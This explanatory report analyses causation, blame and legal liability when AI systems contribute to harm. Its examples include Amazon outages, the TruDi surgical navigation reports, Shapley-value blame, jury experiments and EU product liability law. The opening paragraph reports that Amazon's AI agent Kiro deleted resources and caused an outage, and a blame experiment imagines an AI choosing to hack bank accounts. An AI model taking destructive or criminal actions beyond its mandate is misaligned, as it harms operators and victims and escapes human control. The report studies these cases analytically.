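An incident report based on the public evidence should list both the faulty permissions and Kiro's deletion as contributing factors. Amazon admitted that the permissions were faulty. Anonymous sources reported the deletion, and Amazon did not contradict them on that point in its post, though it had strong reason to. The harm was apparently small, which makes the case less important but doesn't change what caused the harm.

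### The deleted reference to AI

A separate dispute began in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week. One kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document for a meeting about the incidents originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions, and Nolan reports that CNBC also described the deletion. The document was about the retail site, so the deletion is not evidence about the AWS outage in December.

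Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting an engineer's mistake spread too far.

By Amazon's own account, an AI component gave a wrong answer, a person accepted it, and an outage followed. Perhaps better systems would have contained the damage, but in that case the weak systems and the bad advice both contributed to it.

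Amazon would have a better case if the engineer would have made the same mistake without the tool. If the wiki page explicitly gave the outdated instruction, an engineer reading it directly might well have followed it. But if the page was merely old and the tool drew a false conclusion from it, the AI introduced a new error. The word "inferred" suggests that the tool did this, but confirming it would require comparing the wiki page with the tool's answer.

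The deleted phrase could also be consistent with Amazon's denial. The draft described a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of the previous year, while Amazon's reply covers a few outages within one week. A change can be "GenAI-assisted" without containing AI-written code, as in the case of the engineer and the wiki. Even if both the draft and the reply are accurate, the reply does not explain the earlier incidents.

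The deletion is weak evidence. The author may have removed the phrase after checking and finding it wrong, or a manager may have wanted to spare the company embarrassment. Either way, someone at Amazon who was writing about the outages thought at first that AI had played a part. Roytburg cites CNBC's report that Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, also wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction" to the most critical changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI. To learn whether AI-assisted changes fail more often, Amazon would have to compare the failure rate of all such changes with that of similar changes made without AI.

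### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons operate inside the sinuses, close to the brain and the arteries that supply it. It shows where the tip of an instrument is on a scan of the patient's head. Acclarent, then a Johnson & Johnson company, added AI to the system in 2021, about three years after it went on sale.

Reuters reported in February 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries before the change and at least 100 after it. The later reports alleged injuries to at least ten people. In most of those cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was no credible evidence of a causal link between TruDi or its AI and any of the injuries.

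The rise from 8 to 100 is in the number of reports, not the rate per operation. If surgeons used TruDi 12.5 times as often in the later period, the rate would be unchanged. The size of the increase is also uncertain because there were only eight earlier reports. If the reports are independent of one another, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio is about 6 to 30. That is too large for chance alone to explain if surgeons used the system equally often in both periods, but increased use could plausibly account for much of it. Reports are also a poor measure of how many injuries occur, since people do not report every injury.

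A rise in the rate per operation would still not show that the AI was at fault. A navigation system has to match the scan to the patient's head and then track the instrument. If the match is slightly off, or the patient's head moves relative to the tracking equipment, the screen can show the wrong position even if no AI is involved. If the AI only labels parts of the anatomy or suggests a route, it may have had nothing to do with a position error. Integra and Acclarent's records could help distinguish between these explanations.

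| Data needed | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Number of operations with TruDi each year | Whether reports rose faster than use |
| Software version in each operation | Whether the rate changed when hospitals installed the version with AI |
| Whether the AI function was on, and what it displayed | Whether the AI could have influenced the surgeon |
| Recorded instrument position and later scans | Whether the screen was wrong at the moment of injury, and by how much |

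Suppose that, after the change, surgeons used TruDi in 50,000 operations, with the AI function on in 20,000. If 80 of the 100 reports came from those 20,000, there would be 4 reports per 1,000 operations with the function on and about 0.7 with it off. This would be a strong reason to suspect the AI, unless surgeons turned it on mainly for difficult operations. If only 40 reports came from operations with the function on, the rate would be 2 per 1,000 either way, and the AI would look much less likely to be the cause. If hospitals installed the new version at different times, investigators could also analyse the update as a staged rollout.

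For an individual patient, an investigator would also have to ask whether the surgeon would have avoided the injury with a correct display. Surgeons usually also watch the operation through a camera, and a careful surgeon might notice that the anatomy doesn't match the display. But if the display was wrong by a few millimetres near an artery, the surgeon may have had no visible sign of the error or time to correct it.

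Two patients who had strokes after their operations have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One lawsuit claims that the system was arguably safer before Acclarent added AI. The companies deny the allegations, and both lawsuits were pending when Reuters published its report. The lawsuits could force the companies to hand over the device logs from the two operations, but a settlement could end the cases without anyone establishing what was on the screen.

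On the public evidence so far, AI's role is unknown. Integra is correct that the FDA reports do not prove a causal link, but they do not rule one out either. The company is much better placed than the patients to find out how often surgeons used the system, which version they had and whether the AI was on.

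## Dividing responsibility among the people and organisations involved

Suppose an inquiry establishes that the wrong triage label contributed to the patient's death. The family will also want to know whether responsibility lies with the company that developed the tool, the hospital that bought it or the nurse who relied on it. Causation can't be divided among them in percentages. If a death required several things to go wrong, correcting any one of them would have prevented it, so each is a full cause. This is why the probabilities of necessity calculated earlier for the wrong label and the nurse's decision add up to more than 100 per cent.

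Shares of responsibility that add up to 100 per cent can be useful, for example when several parties have to split the cost of compensation, and juries sometimes set them. But an investigator can't work them out from the facts alone, because they depend on the rule chosen for dividing responsibility.

### Two ways to grade responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, grade a party by how close its act came to being decisive:

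degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + *k*)

A party's score is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the harm depended on that party's act alone. A party whose act was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning voters was decisive and scores 1, so the scores add up to 6. If the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6.

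Suppose three things went wrong in a simplified version of the triage case. The developer trained the tool on too few patients with unusual symptoms, the hospital cut triage to one minute per patient, and the nurse did not compare the label with the vital signs. A proper check would have saved the patient, but it required both enough time and a nurse willing to do it.

If the developer had trained the tool properly, the patient would have lived whatever the others did, so *k* is 0 and the developer scores 1. If the hospital had only given the nurse more time, the patient would still have died, because this nurse would not have used it. The hospital's decision becomes decisive only if the nurse also acts differently, so *k* is 1 and the hospital scores 1/2. The nurse scores 1/2 for the same reason. Under the but-for test, the hospital and the nurse could each have escaped all responsibility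 by pointing to the other's failure.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the other method in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use it to divide blame. For each order in which the three parties could correct their mistakes, one at a time, the credit goes to the party whose correction finally saves the patient. A party's *Shapley value* is its average credit over all possible orders.

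The developer, the hospital and the nurse can act in six different orders. In the four where the developer goes first or second, its correction saves the patient. In the other two, the hospital and the nurse have already saved the patient before the developer acts, and the credit goes to whichever of them acted second.

| Party | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 4/6, or 67 per cent |
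| Hospital | 1/2 | 1/6, or 17 per cent |
| Nurse | 1/2 | 1/6, or 17 per cent |
| Total | 2 | 1 |

With more parties it is easier to use the general formula, which Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, adapt to groups of people or machines that make a series of decisions together:

value for party *i* = sum over every group *S* without *i* of [*s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

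In this formula, *n* is the number of parties, *s* is the number in the group *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the harm the group could have prevented by acting as well as possible while everyone else acted as they did. For the hospital, the difference is nonzero only when *S* is the nurse alone, and the weight of that group is (1! × 1!)/3!, or 1/6.

Triantafyllou and colleagues restate a proof that this is the only method with all three of the following attractive properties. The values add up to the total harm. Parties that contribute equally get equal values. A party's value depends only on what it adds to each group, and it never falls when those additions grow.

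The result still depends on whom the investigator counts as a party. Suppose the investigator splits the developer into a data team and a testing team, either of which could have prevented the wrong label. Each team's Shapley value is then 5/12, so the developer's combined share rises from 67 to 83 per cent and the nurse's falls from 17 to 8 per cent, even though nobody has behaved differently. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, each team scores 1 and the nurse's score stays at 1/2.

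### When doing better brings more blame

More troublingly, Triantafyllou and colleagues show that a party's Shapley value can rise when it does a better job. In the triage example, 48 of the 80 wrongly labelled patients who died at home would have survived in hospital. Suppose the nurses start a careful four-minute check on each of the 80, run out of time after one minute, and catch none of them. If they took a quick glance instead, they would save eight. With enough time, the careful check would save all 48, but the glance would still save only eight.

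While the nurses attempt the careful check, 48 patients die. The nurses' Shapley value is 4 deaths and the hospital's is 44, because the hospital could save everyone by allowing more time. If the nurses switch to the glance, 40 patients die. The hospital can then no longer save anyone by itself, because extra time doesn't make a glance more effective, and each side's value is 20. The nurses' share of the blame rises from 4 deaths to 20 even though their switch saved eight lives. A hospital that judged its staff by Shapley values would discourage them from doing what saves the most patients in the time they have.

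Blaming each party only for what it could have improved by itself avoids this problem, but it can assign too much blame or too little. Before the switch, the nurses would be blamed for 8 deaths and the hospital for 48, a total of 56, when only 48 were preventable. After the switch, neither would be blamed for any deaths, although 40 were preventable.

Friedenberg and Halpern describe the same gap with 100 fishermen on a lake, where the fish die out if at least ten people overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects many others to overfish and concludes that holding back would achieve nothing. Hardly any of them is to blame when judged individually. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore judge the group first, and ask how hard it would have been for its members to coordinate. If the fishermen had no common language, the group deserves little blame. At the hospital, a nurse could have told a manager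 that one minute was too short, or the manager could have asked, so coordination would have been fairly easy.

For a single death, the most useful part of these calculations is the underlying list of who could have prevented it alone and who could have done so only if someone else had also acted. An investigator who publishes only the nurse's share, such as 17 per cent, hides the assumptions that produced the number.

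### What each party should have known

Neither score in the table accounts for what each party knew. Chockler and Halpern measure this separately as *blame*, which is a party's expected degree of responsibility given what it believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, while each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

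The degree of blame can be judged by the beliefs a party had or by those it ought to have had. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of the danger, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked, and by that standard the blame is high.

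The same choice greatly changes the nurse's degree of blame. If the nurse reasonably believed that 1 in 200 "low risk" labels was dangerously wrong, the degree of blame is 1/200 × 1/2, or 0.0025. If any nurse should have seen from the blood pressure on the screen that the label was as likely wrong as right, it is 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.25, a hundred times as much.

Friedenberg and Halpern also reduce a person's blame according to the extra cost of acting differently, *c*. They multiply the blame by (*N* − *c*)/*N*, where *N* is a chosen number larger than any of the costs. The larger *N* is, the less the cost reduces blame. If managers punish nurses for overruling the tool, *c* is higher, and a nurse who follows the tool is less to blame.

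Qi, Schölkopf and Jin bring expected knowledge into a framework for AI and humans working together. They consider a system in which the AI decides alone when it is confident and flags the case for a human when it isn't. As the section on comparators explained, they call a bad outcome avoidable if humans alone would not have produced it, and inevitable if they would. They then assign responsibility by three rules:

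- For avoidable outcomes, it lies with the AI and whoever designed the flagging.
- For inevitable outcomes that the AI flagged, it lies with the human.
- For inevitable outcomes that the AI did not flag, it again lies with the AI and whoever designed the flagging.

The last rule relies on expected knowledge. Flagging such a case would have made no difference, since the human would have made the same mistake. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin still hold the AI responsible, because a trustworthy system should always consider whether asking a human might help, and it could not know that asking would be useless.

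The rules were tested on a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, in which a weak image-recognition model stood in for the AI and a stronger one for the doctor. The system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, of which it had flagged only two. Under the rules, the "doctor" is responsible for 2 of the 158 errors.

The triage nurses' responsibility is harder to determine. They send home 800 of the wrongly labelled heart patients and would have sent home 300 of those without a label, so 500 of the discharges are avoidable and 300 inevitable. The AI and its designers are responsible for the 500. The nurses are responsible for the other 300 if showing them a label counts as flagging the case, and for none if it doesn't. The framework can't resolve this because it has no category for a tool that sends every case to a human with the same confident label.

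It also applies the standard of expected knowledge only to the AI. Suppose the patient was grey and sweating, and the nurse would have called a doctor if not for the label. The discharge then counts as avoidable, so the nurse has nothing to answer for, although most people would expect a nurse to notice those signs whatever the screen showed. If the symptoms might instead have misled any nurse, the discharge counts as inevitable, and the nurse may have to answer for it.

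It would be fairer to judge every party by what it should have known. For the nurse, the substitution test described earlier gives a rough answer. If most competent nurses would also have sent the patient home, it is hard to argue that this one should have known better. The hospital could have learned that one minute was too short by timing a few checks. The developer could have counted how many patients with unusual symptoms were in its training data. Both organisations had months to do this, so on these facts, judging by what each party should have known shifts much of the responsibility from the nurse to them.

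### Experiments on blame

Most people who hear about a death assign blame without a formula. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking experiments from March 2026, volunteers rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

Volunteers blamed a person much more than an AI for the same act. They rated the AI's blame at 47 when a user ordered it to hack the accounts, and the person's blame at 87 when an AI gave the order. With 133 volunteers across the two versions, the difference was 1.51 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI following orders has little choice, whereas a person could have refused.

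People don't always blame the human more than the AI. In the version of the story where the user asked only for money and the AI chose the crime, the 50 volunteers rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations.

Carro and Lagnado then added a developer who had failed to test the AI's security properly. The user's blame fell from 50 in an earlier group of 56 people to 36 in a new group of 78 (*p* = 0.044), a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. It fell even though the user in the new story also went grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised, which would normally make the user look worse. The developer received the most blame, at 82. But when the user had ordered the hacking, the user's blame was about 87 with or without the developer.

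Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects blame for other humans but not for the AI, but the evidence for this is thin. The AI's blame also fell, from 74 to 68. This drop was not significant, but neither was the difference between it and the drop in the user's blame. In another experiment, they described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its instructions. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, a larger drop than when they added the developer. Naming any extra party, human or not, may take some blame off the user.

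People seem to blame hospitals more for errors when AI is involved. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, asked 299 people, nearly all in the United Kingdom, about a missed diagnosis. The hospital's average responsibility rating was 4.67 when a doctor alone missed it. The rating was 5.10 when a doctor and an AI both missed it (about 0.3 standard deviations higher than for the doctor alone) and 5.80 when an AI alone did (about 0.7 higher). People were also more inclined to complain and to sue when AI was involved.

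A second study, with 602 people, separated three ways for doctors and AI to work together.

| Who made the diagnosis | Hospital's average responsibility rating |
|---|---|
| AI, with limited oversight by a doctor | 5.68 |
| AI alone | 5.59 |
| AI first, then a doctor who reviewed its output | 5.38 |
| Doctor who combined the AI's input with an independent assessment | 4.87 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 |

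The triage nurse, who reads a label and then decides, is closest to the third row. The hospital's responsibility in that row was rated about 0.4 standard deviations higher than for a doctor alone, and not significantly different from AI alone. Only close collaboration brought it back down to the level for a doctor alone.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*, an article about the research, suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative clinical process. That is reasonable if the collaboration is real. But a hospital that gives its nurses one minute per patient could also describe its triage as collaborative, and it could face fewer complaints without making anyone safer.

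Mock jurors also care about how a doctor used the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75 per cent found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The conclusion and the injury were the same in both versions. In earlier work with the same case, the researchers found that jurors were less likely to hold radiologists liable for agreeing with an AI than for disagreeing with one. The title of another experiment, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, which used a story about a cancer patient and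 a harmful dose of chemotherapy, suggests a similar effect. Doctors who know this have a reason to accept AI advice they doubt.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

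One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the confused crew stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that automation had also left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

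Some of the cases in earlier sections fit this pattern. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber, although the driver had time to brake and so had more than minimal control. Amazon attributed its cloud outage to "user error". Official policy can also assign responsibility in advance. According to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, a 2018 notice from Japan's health ministry treats AI as a tool and leaves final responsibility for a diagnosis with the physician.

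The experiments support Elish's claim less than they might seem to. Carro and Lagnado's volunteers did blame humans more for the same act, but the person in that story had chosen to rob a bank and was fully in control. When the AI chose the crime, volunteers blamed the AI more than the user, and when they heard about a careless developer, they blamed the developer most. Carro and Lagnado also cite two studies in which people blamed self-driving vehicles more than the humans involved, though in another study people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. In the missed-diagnosis studies, people held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved, but those ratings don't show whether the doctor's share fell.

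Elish could reply that the researchers told the volunteers exactly what each party had done, which the public rarely knows. After a real accident, people may hear about "pilot error" or "user error" long before anyone mentions the training data or the staffing, and the organisation that issues the first statement often stands to benefit from that order. The volunteers blamed the user less once they heard about the developer, which fits this reply. It suggests that the nearest human takes the most blame when nobody has named the other parties.

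Elish's central claim is that people with little control still take the blame, and the experiments test this only indirectly. Carro and Lagnado's volunteers rated the user's blame at 87 when the user ordered the hacking and at 50 when the AI chose it, which suggests that less control brings less blame. But the second user, unlike the first, meant no harm, so control may not explain the whole difference. The second hospital study varied how closely the doctor was involved, but it asked volunteers to rate the hospital, not the doctor. A more direct test would give some volunteers a story about a nurse with one minute per patient and others a story about a nurse with ten, name the hospital and the developer in half of the stories, and ask for ratings of all three. If Elish is right, the nurse with one minute should receive nearly as much blame as the nurse with ten, at least when the story doesn't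 mention the hospital and the developer.

Evidence from real disputes is scarce. *Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition* examined 17 disputes over AI systems that diagnose children and judged that in 11 of them liability did not match the cause. Some medical institutions were held liable for faulty algorithms, as Elish would expect, but some developers were held liable for mistakes in how a hospital used the system. The paper is inconsistent about whether 12 or all 17 disputes involved a misdiagnosis, so its figures are weak evidence of how often either kind of mismatch occurs.

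Often nobody visibly takes the blame. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the public response to 1,060 AI incidents. In 51 per cent, those behind the harm made a statement. In 47 per cent, someone took a step towards establishing responsibility, such as an outside audit. Only 25 per cent led to any remedy, and 6 per cent to reported compensation. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the researchers relied on public sources, which seldom mention private settlements.

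## What the law requires to link the harm to the AI

If the dead patient's family sues, a court has to decide whether anyone must pay, even when nobody can be sure what would have happened without the wrong label. Judges mostly apply the same causation rules that they use in cases about factory dust and car crashes. The rules below come from English and American law, and their details vary by country and US state.

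| Rule | Question for the court | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Would the harm have occurred without the defendant's mistake? | What would have happened if the defendant had acted properly |
| More likely than not | Is the answer more than 50 per cent probable? | The same |
| Material contribution | Did the mistake add more than a trivial amount to the harm? | The other causes alone, though the claimant need not prove they would have been harmless |
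| Loss of chance | How much did the mistake reduce the chance of a good outcome? | The chance the patient would have had with proper care |
| Intervening act | Was somebody else's later conduct too unusual to hold the defendant liable for the result? | What people could be expected to do in that position |

### But-for cause and the 50 per cent line

On New Year's Day 1966, three night watchmen in London began vomiting after drinking tea and went to a hospital's emergency department. The doctor on duty did not examine them and told them to go home and see their own doctors. One of them, William Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, the judge found that the hospital had been negligent but rejected the widow's claim, because doctors could not have diagnosed the poisoning and given an antidote in time.

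In both countries, a claimant in an ordinary civil case must show that the defendant's mistake more likely than not caused the harm. A claimant who proves a 51 per cent probability usually receives full compensation, while one who proves 49 per cent receives nothing.

The triage death has a probability of necessity of 37.5 per cent compared with no label and 52.5 per cent compared with a correct one. The court's choice of comparator depends on whom the family sues. If the vendor trained the tool carelessly, it should have supplied a better one, so the comparator is close to a correct label. If the hospital carelessly gave nurses a tool it had not tested, it should have withheld the tool, so the comparator is no label. The family could therefore win against the vendor and lose against the hospital over the same death.

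Even the claim against the vendor is weaker than 52.5 per cent suggests, because a carefully trained tool would still mislabel some patients. If it would have correctly labelled a share *c* of the patients the actual tool mislabelled, the probability of necessity is 0.525 × *c*. If *c* is 0.9, that is about 47 per cent, and the claim fails.

An expert witness could also mislead the court with a true statistic. Of the 1,000 wrongly labelled patients, 942 would survive if nurses saw no label, so the expert could testify that this patient would very probably have lived. But the 942 include everyone who would survive whatever the nurse saw. The patient in the lawsuit went home and died, which makes it more likely that the disease was too severe for treatment to help. Unlike the expert's figure, the 37.5 per cent accounts for this.

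### Material contribution and loss of chance

Some claimants cannot pass the but-for test because several causes acted together. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a Scottish steelworker developed a lung disease from breathing silica dust. Some of the dust came from machines whose extraction equipment the employer had failed to maintain, and the rest from hammers for which no effective extraction existed. The worker could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the avoidable dust, but the House of Lords held the employer liable because that dust had made a material contribution to the disease.

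This rule suits harm that builds up over time. Suppose the triage patient's heart had deteriorated during a six-hour wait for a doctor, and the wrong label had caused two of those hours. The family could argue that those two hours contributed to the damage. The rule helps them less in the original example, where the label could do harm only by changing the nurse's decision, because they would still have to show that it changed her decision.

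Loss of chance is a claim for patients who would probably have done badly even with proper care. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor told a man that a lump was harmless when it was cancer, and the delay cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 per cent. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three to two because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment.

Many American states would have allowed it. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award to the family of a man whose doctor had missed his stomach cancer. The jury had put his chance of survival before the mistake at 37.5 per cent (by coincidence, one of the triage figures), so the family received 37.5 per cent of $875,000, or $328,125. The court's formula is

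compensation = full value of the loss × (chance with proper care − chance after the mistake)

In the triage case, 94.2 per cent of the mislabelled patients would survive with no label, and 91.2 per cent survive with the wrong one. If the court values a death at $1 million, the formula gives each bereaved family 3 per cent of that, or $30,000. This is more than they would get under the 50 per cent rule, but the hospital would still pay far too little overall. If all 88 bereaved families claimed, it would pay $2.64 million for 30 excess deaths valued at $30 million. The other 912 patients lost the same chance of survival, but because they survived, there is no death to claim for.

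Multiplying the loss by the probability of necessity avoids the shortfall. Each of the 80 families whose relative died at home would receive $375,000, for a total of $30 million. The two methods give the same result when the mistake leaves the patient with no chance of survival. They differ most when nearly everyone survives, as in triage.

The Massachusetts court limited its ruling to medical malpractice, so the family could not count on using it against a software vendor.

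### When somebody else's mistake breaks the chain

The vendor may argue that the nurse's decision was an *intervening act* that broke the chain of causation between the wrong label and the death. Courts sometimes accept this argument when the intervening act was an honest mistake. In *Knightley v Johns* (1982), a careless driver overturned a car in a one-way tunnel. The police inspector in charge forgot to close the tunnel and then sent two officers back through it against the traffic, where an oncoming car hit one of them. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector's mistakes had broken the chain, so the careless driver was not liable for the officer's injuries.

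A foreseeable mistake normally doesn't break the chain of causation, especially if it is the very danger that made the defendant's conduct careless. A vendor sells a triage tool so that nurses will rely on its labels. If the vendor also knows that they have one minute per patient, it should foresee that one of them will accept a wrong label. The experiments on automation bias and the hospital's own pass-through rate of 80 per cent would help the family show this. They would also weaken a hospital's defence that a trained nurse had reviewed the label.

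The vendor would have a much better argument if the nurse had read a recall notice and used the tool anyway, or had recognised the heart disease and sent the patient home to free a bed. It would also have helped the vendor to have given a clear warning about unusual heart symptoms. American makers of prescription drugs can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, and a vendor might ask a court to treat its tool the same way.

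### Indirect causation under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, serious incidents include deaths that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents to the authorities, within 10 days of learning of the incident if someone has died. A report does not make the provider liable to the family, but it could lead to an official investigation.

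The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025) uses a but-for test: a malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. The guidance expressly includes harm that occurs through human decisions. In one example, which closely resembles the triage case, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. In another, a lender refuses a loan because a scoring system has wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable.

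Without the malfunction, the tool works, so the implied comparison seems to be with a correct label. The draft is vaguer about how certain the provider has to be. It also counts harm that was "reasonably likely" or "more probable" not to have occurred without the malfunction, and a probability of 37.5 per cent might meet the first description but not the second. It excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors" by users, but a nurse who believes a wrong label is making a fairly predictable error.

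The medical examples are a little odd, because Article 73 requires providers of AI systems that are medical devices to report only violations of fundamental rights. Deaths fall under the separate rules for medical devices. If the triage tool is a medical device, its provider would not have to report the death under the AI Act, even though the guidance describes the tool's error almost exactly.

The Commission planned to issue guidance on incident reporting during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

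It is also unclear whether anyone has to report yet. The EU amendment that postponed the log-keeping duties did not postpone Article 73. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats it as in force since then for AI in certain regulated products. But the amendment did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, to the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the log-keeping duties. It also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before those rules apply, unless their designs later change significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Read literally, the exemption covers every high-risk system now in use, so the reporting duty may have no practical effect before December 2027.

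### The new Product Liability Directive

Claims for compensation fall under a different law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers earlier products. If the hospital bought its triage tool before that date, the 1985 directive applies unless a later update changes the tool so substantially that it counts as a new product.

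The new directive treats software, including AI that runs in the cloud, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for the harm their defective products cause even if they were not careless. A hospital that develops a triage tool for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong label does not prove this, since no triage tool is always right. The family might instead show that the tool missed heart disease with unusual symptoms far more often than anyone would accept. Under the directive, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the vendor could not defend an unsafe tool merely by warning that clinicians must check every label. Courts must also consider how people can be expected to use a product, including their lapses of concentration.

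The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the vendor to present technical material in an easily understood form.

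The directive also tells courts to presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them:

- *A defect*, if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A tool that cannot keep legally required logs breaks such a rule.
- *The causal link*, if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically fits the defect.
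- *Either or both*, if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works.

The second presumption could decide the triage case. If the family proves that the tool is defective because it misses unusual heart disease, a death from such disease is the kind of harm that typically fits the defect. The vendor would then have to show that the nurse would have sent the patient home anyway, or that the patient would have died in hospital. If nobody could find out what the nurse would have done, the vendor would lose, although normally the family would.

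The third presumption is harder to predict because the directive does not define "likely". According to the directive, national courts often require a high degree of probability, so a 52.5 per cent chance could fail the ordinary test in some countries but still be enough for the presumption.

Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes an earlier step in this direction, a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. Under the ruling, if a group of devices failed much more often than normal, a court could treat any device in the group as defective without proof that the device itself was faulty. The new directive allows similar reasoning about products from the same series. This could matter a great deal for software, because every hospital with the same version has the same tool, so a family could use its errors at other hospitals as evidence.

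The nurse's mistake would not reduce what the vendor owes the family, because the directive does not let a manufacturer pay less when a third party also contributed to the harm. The vendor could try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. Only fault by the injured person, or by someone that person is responsible for, can reduce the compensation.

The family would still have to prove that the nurse used the tool, and the directive may not give them access to the records they need. Its disclosure duty applies only between the claimant and the defendant. If the family sues the vendor but the hospital holds the logs, national law determines whether the family can see them. National law also governs claims about the hospital's staffing or the nurse's judgement.

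The directive also does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. According to the Commission's draft, a loan applicant suffers indirect harm when an AI system wrongly flags them as unreliable, but they could not claim compensation for the lost loan under the directive.

### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury faced a similar question about shared fault in 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV belonging to Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, killing Benavides Leon and badly injuring Angulo.

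On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla partly responsible. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis from a law firm that defends companies, calls this the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. The jury put Tesla's share of the fault at 33 per cent, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), leaving 67 per cent for McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, so the jury must have valued the total losses at about $130 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate.

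The 33 per cent is Tesla's share of the fault, not the probability that Autopilot affected whether the harm occurred. The jury could hold Tesla liable only because it did not accept that McGee's distraction had broken the chain of causation.

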